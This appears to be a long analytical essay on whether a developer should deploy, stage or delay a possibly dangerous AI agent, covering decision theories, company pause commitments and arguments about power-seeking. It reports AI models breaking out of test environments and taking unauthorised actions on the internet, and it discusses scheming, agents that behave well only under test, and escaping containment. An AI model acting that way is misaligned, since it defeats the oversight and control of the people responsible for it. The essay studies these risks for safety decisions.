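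A catastrophe that the developer can't influence causes a different problem. Suppose a third column represents a rival's agent that destroys everything, with a loss of 5,000 in every row. All three acts have the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equally. The developer could break the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, which would favour delay. But if delay made the rival's attack even slightly worse, say by leaving people without AI defences, maximin would rule it out for that reason alone. Minimax regret handles the unavoidable catastrophe much better, because every act has zero regret in that column, so staging remains the choice.

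Losses from delay can also remove the menu dependence in the running example. If delay loses more than 10 whether the agent is benign or disastrous, minimax regret selects staging even when deploying is not an option. This gives the developer a fairly good case for staging, provided staging limits the damage.

A defender of maximin could also apply Gardiner's test of realism to the delay row and dismiss some of Bostrom's scenarios as far-fetched. But if the developer takes seriously the possibility that its own agent will cause a disaster, it is hard to dismiss the possibility that a rival will release one recklessly. When both acting and waiting could realistically end in catastrophe, the developer will want to know which catastrophe is more likely, but maximin ignores probabilities.

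## Plans that do acceptably in many futures and can be revised

Planners of flood defences and water supplies have a milder version of the developer's problem. What they build lasts for decades, they can't agree on probabilities, and both building and waiting can go badly. Many of them now look for a plan that gives tolerable results under many different assumptions and that they can change as they learn more, rather than the best act.

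### Testing a plan against many futures

The method called robust decision making grew out of an argument at RAND. In 1982, as a British fleet sailed to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, people at RAND who distrusted its computer models of combat challenged the modellers to predict the campaign. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and the modellers had two months to do the analysis. They declined, saying their models were for insight and not prediction. Lempert, who helped develop the method, thinks the sceptics asked the wrong question, because a model that can't predict a war might still help a navy decide which ships to send. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as better decisions instead of better predictions.

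Robust decision making starts with the options, whereas a conventional risk calculation requires people to agree on probabilities before they can rank the options. The people involved state their goals, the options they are considering and what they are unsure of, and analysts build a computer model that connects them. The analysts run each option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without claiming that any combination is the most likely. They then search the results for the conditions under which each option fails. The group compares the options, designs a new one that guards against the failures, and tests that as well. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water supply, energy and coastal protection among the method's uses.

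Around 2000, Lempert and David Robalino used this approach to ask whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as taxing carbon. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly firms learn about new technology from one another. They generated 1,611 futures that all reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions by the middle of this century. A tax alone did best where climate damage was small or new technology spread easily, and a tax with a subsidy did best elsewhere. Wrongly choosing the combination lost much less than wrongly choosing the tax alone. They then ran a computer search for futures that would overturn this result and found no plausible ones.

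We can make the same comparison with the deployment table. Suppose four advisers put p at 0.4%, 12%, 33% and 90%. The first three figures are close to the superforecasters' median, the AI experts' 75th percentile and Scott Alexander's estimate, and the fourth represents the most worried people. The table shows how far each act falls short of the best act, given each adviser's estimate.

| p | Best act | Shortfall of deploying | Shortfall of staging | Shortfall of delay |
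|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.4% | Deploy | 0 | 36 | 96 |
| 12% | Stage | 75 | 0 | 43 |
| 33% | Stage | 277 | 0 | 14 |
| 90% | Delay | 890 | 66 | 0 |
| **Largest shortfall** | | **890** | **66** | **96** |

Staging is the robust choice, since no adviser thinks it falls more than 66 short of the best act. This is minimax regret applied to the advisers' expected values. Analysts often prefer to count the futures in which an option's shortfall is tolerable, which gives less weight to the extremes. If the developer tolerates a shortfall of 70, staging is acceptable in all four futures, delay in three and deploying in one. If it tolerates only 30, staging and delay tie at two each. The choice of futures also matters, because deploying would be best in every future if all four advisers put p below 4.2%. The developer therefore still has to choose which advisers to listen to, even though it doesn't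 have to say which one is right.

Now suppose that limited use doesn't limit the damage, so that staging a disastrous agent loses 1,000 instead of 80. Deploying then dominates staging, whose largest shortfall rises to 894, and delay becomes the robust choice. Staging's largest shortfall already exceeds delay's once the staged loss passes about 113.

The developer learns more by looking for the conditions under which staging fails. Staging is worse than delay when p times the staged loss is greater than 60 times (1 − p). Staging remains better until the staged loss reaches 440 if p is 12%, but only until about 122 if p is 33%. An adviser who is fairly worried about the agent therefore needs to be fairly confident about containment to prefer staging. In the terms of a planning method that RAND developed for the US Army, containment is the "load-bearing" assumption of a staged release, because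 the plan would fail without it.

The method is weaker for AI than for climate policy. Robalino and Lempert could reject any future that didn't reproduce 50 years of economic history. Nobody has a model of a superhuman agent that could pass a comparable test, so the developer can only try its plan on futures that somebody has thought of and considers plausible.

### How wrong the estimate can be

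The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory also looks for robust acts, but it starts from a best estimate. According to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, the main question is how far data and models can be wrong before an act stops giving an adequate result. If p₀ is the estimate of p, and r is the lowest expected value that the developer will accept, the robustness of an act A is

α(A) = the largest α for which EV(A) ≥ r at every p within α of p₀.

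Suppose the estimate of p is 3% and the developer requires an expected value of at least 20. Deploying meets the requirement until p reaches 7.3%, so its robustness is 4.3 percentage points. Staging meets it until p reaches 28.6%, a robustness of 25.6 points, and delay never meets it. The developer should therefore stage. If the developer required 55, however, deploying would be more robust, at 1.1 points compared with 0.6 for staging.

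The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap theory for years. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, proves that it is a special case of maximin, although Ben-Haim had presented it as radically different from all existing theories. In the proof, the decision maker picks an act and an α. Nature then picks the worst p within α of the estimate. The decision maker scores α if the act still meets the requirement, and zero if it doesn't. Maximin applied to this game gives the same answer as info-gap theory. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) quotes Ben-Haim's view that the two still differ because his method lets people choose a policy without specifying how wrong their model is. The proof is sound, but by itself it does little to discredit info-gap theory, since a special case of maximin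 could still be useful.

Sniedovich's other criticism is more damaging. The theory considers only the neighbourhood of the estimate, and under severe uncertainty the estimate may be little better than a guess. Staging would have a robustness of 25.6 points whether p could be at most 30% or as high as 99%. In Sniedovich's example, an investor divides money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the investor estimates the returns at 16 and 14, the theory recommends putting 60% into the first asset, with a robustness of 7.2. If both estimates are 20, it recommends an even split, and the robustness nearly doubles to 14.1, although only the guess has changed. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, adds that engineers have long used the same measure, called the "radius of stability", for small disturbances around a known value.

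Info-gap theory is therefore a reasonable way for a developer to check how wrong a trusted estimate can be before a plan stops giving acceptable results. It doesn't help if the developer has no reason to trust an estimate of 3% more than one of 33%.

### Deciding in advance when to change course

Dutch water planners developed a related method after national climate scenarios changed in 2006 and they had to revise every plan based on the old ones. They first worked out how much conditions would have to change before a particular defence failed. For example, one sea wall might withstand a sea-level rise of one metre and another a rise of two. They then used climate scenarios to estimate when each wall would fail. This let them draw a map of possible sequences of measures, called adaptive pathways, showing which measures could follow others and which early choices would rule out later ones.

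The planners carry out the first measure and watch for signs that they need the next. *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time* distinguishes signposts (the indicators that people monitor) from triggers (the values at which the next action begins). A trigger must leave enough time to act. If the sea is rising by a centimetre a year and a higher wall takes 20 years to build, planners whose current wall was built for a one-metre rise must start when the rise reaches 80 centimetres. A good signpost gives few false alarms and misses few real changes. The damage planners want to prevent is often a bad signpost, because severe floods are too rare to reveal a trend in time.

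A developer that waited for a disaster before changing course would make the same mistake on a larger scale. It could instead plan to switch the agent off at any attempt to enter systems outside its permitted area. The developer would also have to remain able to switch it off, for instance by running the agent only on its own computers, because it could not recall copies from other people's.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why such options are valuable in their 1974 paper on developing wild land, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. People who build on the land can't undo the decision if they later discover that it was worth more wild, whereas people who wait can still build. Arrow and Fisher showed that this difference is a reason to wait when people expect to learn more, even if they aren't averse to risk.

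Suppose the developer has a p of 12% and can commission a free study that will establish for certain whether the agent is benign, without losing any benefits by waiting. The study has an 88% chance of clearing the agent, in which case the developer will deploy it and gain 100. Otherwise the developer will leave it switched off. Waiting for the study has an expected value of 88, compared with 43.2 for staging the release at once. If the study has only an even chance of settling the question, and the developer will stage the release if it doesn't, waiting is worth 65.6. If the study can't reveal anything, waiting adds nothing. A developer that deploys first might learn just as much about the agent, but too late to avoid the loss.

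Unlike Arrow and Fisher's wild land, which will still be there next year, the opportunity facing the agent's developer may disappear during a delay. If a rival's release could make the agent worthless in the meantime, even the perfect study is worth waiting for only if the opportunity has at least a 49% chance of surviving. Someone who thinks delay will give a less careful company control of the future could therefore accept everything Arrow and Fisher proved and still want to go ahead.

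Staging helps only if the first uses are survivable and reveal enough about the danger to make the developer stop. If early uses do little damage but the developer learns nothing from them, staging just delays the full loss.

### Resilience and if-then commitments

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt measures that don't work or do harm if they act before they have good evidence, but they may leave people unprotected if they wait for it. Adaptive planners try to avoid both problems by agreeing early on what evidence would justify a burdensome measure and adopting the measure only once that evidence appears.

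In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means making society better at coping with shocks without having to foresee them. They recommend measures such as reporting AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences outside the AI companies. An email filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whichever AI system wrote it. Many of these measures would be worth having whether p is 0.4% or 33%. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, which would leave time to recover from mistakes and adapt. Resilience offers much less protection against an agent whose first serious attack makes recovery impossible.

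AI companies have mostly preferred if-then commitments, which resemble the triggers in an adaptive pathway. Anthropic (2026) uses the term for its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023. Under that policy, a model that could help people make biological weapons, for example, would need stricter safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy specified the early levels in detail and left the later ones largely undefined until Anthropic knew more about the systems they would cover.

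Anthropic did act on its triggers. It introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025, and it says the policy led it to build better filters against dangerous requests. But the triggers were harder to read than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a study is finished, more powerful models are available. A Dutch planner would recognise this as a signpost that is neither reliable nor early enough. When Anthropic was unsure, it added the safeguards anyway, which is a sensible rule as long as they are affordable.

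### Whether companies kept to their triggers

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor calls the old rule a "binary trigger" and reports that the company wanted more flexible responses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies will set the pace and the world may become less safe. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It will also publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them, but says these are not hard commitments.

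Like Cowen's case against standing still, the argument about rivals is reasonable on its own terms. But Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It removed the pause because it expected keeping the pledge to become too damaging, so the pledge was never tested in the circumstances where people might have relied on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no AI company's safety commitments are worth much.

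Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be a living document, and it had issued three further versions by the end of May. Anyone who recommends adaptive plans has to accept some revision, since people should be able to replace a trigger that turns out to be badly chosen. But a company can revise its plan because it has learned something about the danger or because stopping has become expensive, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Robalino and Lempert's climate study avoided the problem by assuming that later legislatures would stick to the rules for the tax and the subsidy. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough.

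A few months later, two leading companies did stop some of their training. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pause followed the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic had several incidents of its own. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in three, Claude models broke into real computer systems after a mistake in setting up an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. In another, a model that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately connected to the internet took a series of unauthorised actions there. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their trial-and-error training. Most of that training had resumed by the start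 of September.

Both companies seem to have decided on these pauses after the incidents, rather than following a trigger set beforehand. Nolan (2026) links each pause to attacks by AI agents. OpenAI's treatment of Astra, its most capable model family, came closer to an if-then commitment. The company had defined a critical level of cyber capability in advance, but it was still working out its response when it decided that Astra might have reached that level. It then required its strictest security for all work on the model, and said in August that a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs would remain paused until they met the new security standard.

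An improvised pause is much better than none, and no list of triggers will cover every kind of incident. The pauses also support the case for staging, because the companies found a problem while it was survivable and then stopped. But they are weak evidence that a company would stop for years while its rivals continued, since they lasted only weeks and affected only some of the work.

The incidents also weaken the assumption that staging depends on. In the three break-ins that Anthropic reported first, a configuration error was enough to let the models out of their test environment. Anthropic says that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious, so it learned about the problem only when containment failed. A developer with a more capable agent could not count on surviving the first such failure. Before relying on a staged loss of 80, the developer should ask outsiders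 to try to break the containment, and agree with them beforehand on which results would stop the release and who could allow it to restart.

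## Whether outcomes can be predicted when actions cannot

Outsiders who test an agent's containment can only try the attacks they think of, and a superhuman agent may think of others. Some people conclude that nobody can forecast what such an agent will do, and that any value of p is therefore guesswork. Others reply, usually with chess as their example, that people can often predict the outcome of an agent's actions without predicting the actions themselves.

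### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

The writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a character much cleverer than the author would do.

The entry *Vingean uncertainty* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, describes being unable to predict a more capable agent's actions but able to predict some of their results. Its example is the chess program Deep Blue. Anyone who could foresee all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves, so its programmers gave up the ability to foresee them when they built a program that played better than they did. But they still knew that it would try to win, and the stronger it became, the surer they could be that it would succeed.

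Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities that a spectator assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The spectator has the same expectations about either program's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move by Deep Blue probably has a strength that the spectator missed, whereas a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

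A forecast of the result can contain information that a forecast of the actions lacks. For example, a developer could give a low probability to every route on its event tree and still have good reason to expect a capable agent to find some route to the result.

The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, puts numbers on such forecasts. If D is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, the stronger player's expected score is

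1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players expect 50%. A lead of 400 points gives 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. Nobody needs to know a single move to use the formula, but somebody does need the results of many earlier games, because the ratings come from them.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits its claim, that a superhuman player's moves cannot be predicted, to games too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, an ordinary person can learn never to lose, so no opponent can be superhuman.

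### What the impossibility results cover

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. The proof extends the argument about Deep Blue from chess to all decisions. Anyone who could predict the system's decisions would be as smart as the system, but by definition the system is smarter than any human.

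At most, this rules out predicting every decision without help. A beginner can foresee some of Deep Blue's moves, such as recapturing a queen, without playing nearly as well. One reader of Arbital's entry on Vinge's Principle points out that someone with enough paper and time could carry out Deep Blue's calculations by hand and get every move right. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can be better than chance, and that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps in between. His claim about exact actions is therefore compatible with Arbital's claim about some of the results.

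Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, though people can still make AI safer. That is a good reason to distrust guarantees, but the developer in the deployment table needs only a rough value of p, and the proof does not affect whether the developer can estimate one.

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result showing that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible computer program, whether it will do a particular thing, such as ever print a certain word. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. Yampolskiy quotes the researchers Rahwan and Cebrian, who infer that there are fundamental limits on verifying, without running it, that "a particular piece of code" will always behave well.

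The theorem doesn't support this inference, because it concerns a procedure that must work for every program. People can often settle the matter for a particular program. Anyone who reads a program that prints a zero and stops can see that it will never print a word. A developer can also choose to build only programs that it knows how to check. The theorem also allows programs to run forever. If a program can run for only an hour and has a limited number of possible inputs, someone could in principle try them all, though that might take longer than the age of the universe.

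Checking a modern AI system is very hard for a different reason. Training produces billions of numbers whose combined effect nobody fully understands. Rice's theorem has no bearing on whether researchers will overcome this. A rough prediction may be possible even when an exact one is not. Yampolskiy describes work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. In some of them, the only way to find the exact pattern is to run the rules step by step, but a simpler set of rules still reproduces the large-scale behaviour.

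### What the chess example leaves out

Deep Blue's programmers gave it the goal of winning, and the rules of chess limited it to legal moves. A superhuman agent would get its goals from training, and its makers might not know what they were. It could also act in ways nobody had thought to forbid. If its goal were to cure diseases without harming anyone, its ability to achieve that goal would be beneficial.

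In the deployment table, this means splitting p into two parts. Let c be the chance that the agent's goals conflict with people's so badly that its success would be a disaster, and let w be the chance that it prevails if they do. Then p is roughly c × w. The table sets w at 50% for an even contest, 91% for an agent 400 rating points ahead of humanity, and 99% for one 800 points ahead.

| Chance of conflicting goals (c) | p if w is 50% | p if w is 91% | p if w is 99% | Best act |
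|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.0% | Deploy |
| 10% | 5.0% | 9.1% | 9.9% | Stage |
| 30% | 15.0% | 27.3% | 29.7% | Stage |
| 60% | 30.0% | 54.6% | 59.4% | Stage if w is 50%, otherwise delay |

Raising w from 91% to 99% doesn't change the best act in any row, but changing c often does. If the agent is certain to prevail, p equals c. The more confident the developer is in the agent's capability, the more of the developer's uncertainty about p comes from uncertainty about the agent's goals.

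The ratings are only an analogy, because there is no record of contests between humanity and superhuman agents. People would also start with large advantages, including control of the agent's computers and electricity. Chess players sometimes even up a game by removing some of the stronger player's pieces, and a big enough handicap can cancel out a rating gap. Heninger and Johnson, in *superintelligence is not omniscience*, argue that chaos makes parts of the future, possibly including some human behaviour, impossible for any intelligence to predict. A commenter replied that a good pinball player keeps the ball where it is easy to control instead of predicting its path far ahead. An agent might likewise prevail by steering events.

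### What almost any agent would want

If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, capability alone gives no information about c. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the thesis as the claim that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal. A highly intelligent system could devote itself to making paperclips and never conclude that the goal was silly.

People who expect disaster argue that they can predict it without knowing the agent's final goal. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence is that some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final ones, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, staying switched on and acquiring resources would help an agent make paperclips or calculate the digits of π. If the thesis is strong enough, c is high for nearly every goal except the few that include a proper concern for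 people.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the idea precise with a "random agent", which has randomly generated values and does whatever best satisfies them. An intermediate goal is convergent if such an agent is likely to choose the options that serve it. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a room where the agent can choose among three. If each of the four outcomes has an independent random value, the best one is behind the second door three times out of four. With 99 outcomes behind the second door, the agent would choose it 99% of the time. Staying on resembles the second door because it leaves the agent more outcomes to choose from than being switched off.

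The philosopher Dmitri Gallow thinks this shows less than people suppose. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports his finding that random desires bias an agent towards certain choices but don't guarantee them. These biases include one towards keeping its present desires and one towards choices that leave more options open later. In the example with four outcomes, the agent still picks the single outcome a quarter of the time. The answer also changes if we count the three outcomes in the room as one, which is the same problem that arose earlier with the principle of indifference.

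*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends Gallow's criticism. It credits Gallow with showing that three constraints on what we may assume about an agent's desires leave few convergent goals, and that nobody can show agents will seek power in a troubling sense without more substantial assumptions about them. Some of those assumptions may be technical ones about how the system is built. An agent that likes to keep its options open might be content with a spare computer, which would not be troubling. To conclude that it would disempower humanity, one has to assume that it wants much more than people would willingly give it, and that it would see taking this by force as better than trading for it.

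*The Veto Variable* answers that the possibility of being overruled by people is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its final goal, so the argument requires no assumption about how goals are distributed. But it concedes that knowing an incentive's direction without its size isn't enough to make a prediction. This matters to the developer because an incentive to avoid being switched off might be strong enough to produce a c of 60%, or so weak that other considerations nearly always outweigh it.

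*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that these scenarios assume a single overriding goal that determines all the others. Humans and other evolved creatures have no such goal, and the paper argues that truly intelligent AI would have to be just as flexible and opportunistic. This makes an AI that turns everything into paperclips less likely. The argument is less reassuring about capable agents in general, because an agent with many changeable goals can still push weaker creatures aside, as people have done to many animals.

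### Counting the goals that training might produce

Counting possible goals can also lead to a high c. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith, who also devised the six-step chain, examined whether a system might behave well in training only to gain power later, which he calls scheming. The counting argument is that far more goals would give a system a reason to scheme than would make it behave well for the reasons its trainers want. If training selects any goal that leads to good behaviour, it will probably select one that leads to scheming. Carlsmith put more trust in a looser version of the argument, that because scheming could arise in so many ways, it should be taken seriously unless something about training rules it out.

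Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never work. Suppose a network learns from labelled pictures of cats and dogs and then has to label ten new ones. Only one of the 1,024 ways to label them is completely right, so simple counting would give the network about a 0.1% chance of success, but trained networks often label all ten correctly. Training strongly favours some solutions over others, so the number of possible solutions is a poor guide to which one it will find.

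This is a convincing objection to estimating c by counting, but much weaker evidence that c is low. Trainers can tell from the new pictures that the network learned a pattern they wanted, because they know the right labels. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every case the trainers can check, success in those cases doesn't reveal which goal the system has. Carlsmith's looser version also still has some force, because in it he asks for a reason to think training avoids schemers, and the success of neural networks is only part of such a reason. The developer therefore can't rely on a count and still needs evidence about what training favours.

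In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it. They claim to know that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but not how or when. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* summarises their argument as adding to instrumental convergence the claim that an AI's goals are unlikely to match those of humans, so the AI would treat humans as obstacles and be capable of killing them all.

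Yudkowsky and Soares think that both c and w are close to 1. Chess is a good argument for a high w if the agent is sufficiently superior, but it can't support a high c, because a chess opponent's goal is already known. Bostrom once made a very different prediction about the outcome. In a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, he suggested that people could forecast the world after superintelligence by working out what values its creators would have, since the creators should be able to influence its values and it would then reshape the world to fit them. All three agree that the outcome follows from the agent's goals. They disagree about whether its creators can choose those goals, and being able to predict who will win a chess game doesn't help to settle that.

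### Systematic and erratic mistakes

All these arguments assume that a capable agent consistently pursues some goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned this in a blog post, pointing out that humans are the smartest creatures, yet their behaviour is often a self-defeating "hot mess". If AI systems also become less consistent as they become more capable, a superhuman agent could be less like Deep Blue and more like RandomBlue, and nobody could foresee where its actions would lead.

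Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, and each model usually attempted each one at least 30 times. The researchers divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around the typical one. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes show no consistent tendency.

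The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Hägele and colleagues found the same when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, though both were about equally accurate. The effect of size was less clear. In larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, variance made up less of the error on easy questions but tended to make up more on the hardest ones, a trend the researchers call noisy. A second family of models showed a similar pattern, but a third did not. They concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

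Critics objected to both the measure and the conclusion. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM points out that a model that almost never makes mistakes can still have very high error-incoherence, so the measure is little guide to whether a superintelligence would pursue its goals effectively. One of the researchers replied that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and that "coherence" had been a confusing word. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent". *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the result on reasoning length. For many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning may lead to only one or two answers and a long one to several, in which case the result would reflect the questions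 rather than the models.

The most damaging reply came in October, when Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) showed in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that a model which gives the right answer eight times out of nine gets the maximum error-incoherence of 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125. When the most common answer is right, there is practically no bias, so all the remaining error counts as variance. As models improve, their most common answer is right on more questions, and the score can rise even while the answers become steadier. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question differ. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the three families.

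Graham and colleagues also ran their own test, using 175 clear questions that were either important or had an obvious good answer. Each model answered every question 20 times, and an AI judge sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5, took the equivalent of about 1.06 positions per question. A model that other researchers had trained to write insecure code took about 2.4, and described itself in five incompatible ways when asked who it was. The test was designed to catch only glaring contradictions, so Graham and colleagues don't claim that the leading models are coherent. Answering questions consistently is also much easier than consistently carrying out a plan over several weeks.

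*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared how four models behaved when they repeated the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the most accurate and the most consistent, averaging 2.3 different sequences of actions, while Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2. Consistent behaviour usually went with correct answers, but on the 36 hardest tasks it went with wrong answers for three of the four models. The study defined hard tasks as those that the models mostly got wrong, which makes a consistent answer more likely to be wrong, so this result is weaker evidence of systematic error than it appears.

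Together, these results don't support the idea that larger models are generally more erratic. They are better evidence that mistakes become more varied over long stretches of work, though nobody has fully separated this from the difficulty of the tasks. They provide hardly any evidence about c. Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with a known right answer to measure bias, which they acknowledge limits what they can learn about open-ended or hidden goals.

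Consistency could still affect w. Suppose an agent with conflicting goals must complete 20 steps to cause a disaster, and one lapse is enough to stop it. If it has a 90% chance of staying on course at each step, it succeeds about 12% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds about 82% of the time. With a c of 60%, p would be about 7% in the first case and 49% in the second, so the developer would stage the less reliable agent and delay the more reliable one. An agent that can notice and correct its lapses would succeed more often than this. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts reduced variance, but an agent often can't undo a real-world action and try again.

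Erratic agents can also cause disasters by accident, a risk that c × w leaves out. If an agent makes a ruinous blunder once in 10,000 tasks, the chance of at least one in 1,000 tasks is about 9.5%, which is high enough to make staging better than deploying. Engineers can estimate this kind of risk more easily, because they can infer the rate of ruinous blunders from many less serious failures, provided that the serious ones have similar causes.

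### A test that could settle the question

An experiment could show whether the chess argument extends to agents whose goals nobody has specified exactly. Researchers would give several generations of agents long, unfamiliar tasks that could go wrong in many ways, and run each task many times. Forecasters who knew how the agents had been trained, but had not seen the runs, would predict both the agents' actions and the final results. Only the unintended results would test the argument further, because predicting that an agent will complete its assigned task is like predicting that Deep Blue will win at chess.

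If forecasts of the unintended results became more accurate with each generation while forecasts of the actions became less accurate, outcomes would be predictable in the way that people who cite chess suppose. This would also show that the forecasters could infer something about the agents' goals from how the agents were trained, and the developer could use the same methods to estimate c. If forecasts of the results also became less accurate, the developer would have little reason to trust any estimate of p for a still more capable agent, whether 1% or 99%. Either finding would have to be extrapolated from weaker agents to a superhuman one, and it would be much less informative if the agents could tell that they were in an experiment.

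## Whether tests are evidence about an agent that can recognise them

Insurers rely on records like a thousand tests without trouble, but such a record supports a forecast about an agent only if the agent will behave after release as it did in the tests. Engineers rarely worry about this with valves, because a valve can't detect whether it is on a test bench or in a reactor. An agent that can tell a test from real use, and would gain something from being released, has a reason to behave well in tests whatever it intends to do later.

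Running more trials isn't enough, because a large sample is only one of three conditions that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives for inferring later behaviour from a test. The test cases must also resemble real use, and a pass must reflect a general property of the system rather than its having learned to pass the test.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose the developer starts with a p of 12% and runs one trial, which a benign agent always passes. Let q be the chance that a disastrous agent passes too. By Bayes' rule, the probability of disaster after a pass is

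0.12q / (0.12q + 0.88).

| Chance that a disastrous agent passes (q) | p after a pass | Deploy | Stage | Best act |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 85.2 | 58.1 | Deploy |
| 50% | 6.4% | 29.8 | 51.1 | Stage |
| 90% | 10.9% | −20.2 | 44.7 | Stage |
| 100% | 12.0% | −32.0 | 43.2 | Stage |

Delay has a value of 0 in every row. A pass makes deploying the best act only if q is below about 32%. The developer sees the same result in every row, so it has to estimate q from something other than the result.

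In this example a benign agent always passes, so a single failure raises p to 100%, and the developer should delay. The agent's ability to recognise trials therefore makes a pass less informative but doesn't weaken the evidence from a failure.

Repeating the trial helps if the results are independent. If a disastrous agent had an independent 90% chance of passing each time, eleven passes in a row would bring p just below 4.2%. But suppose that 90% of disastrous agents recognise every trial and pass, and the other 10% fail the first one. Then p is 10.9% after one pass, and further passes don't change it.

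### Opponents who read the risk assessment

Terrorism analysts faced this problem before AI developers did. A standard formula for protecting American infrastructure calculates risk by multiplying threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attack succeeds) and consequence (the damage if it does). *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) argued that methods based on this formula can fail to direct money where it would reduce risk most.

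Multiplying average probabilities can understate the risk from an attacker who chooses when to act. If someone leaves a door unlocked one day in ten, and a burglar tries it on those days and no others, the chance of a burglary on any given day is 10%. Multiplying the 10% chance of an attempt by the 10% chance that the door is unlocked gives only 1%. The same calculation would understate the risk from an agent that misbehaves only when nobody is checking.

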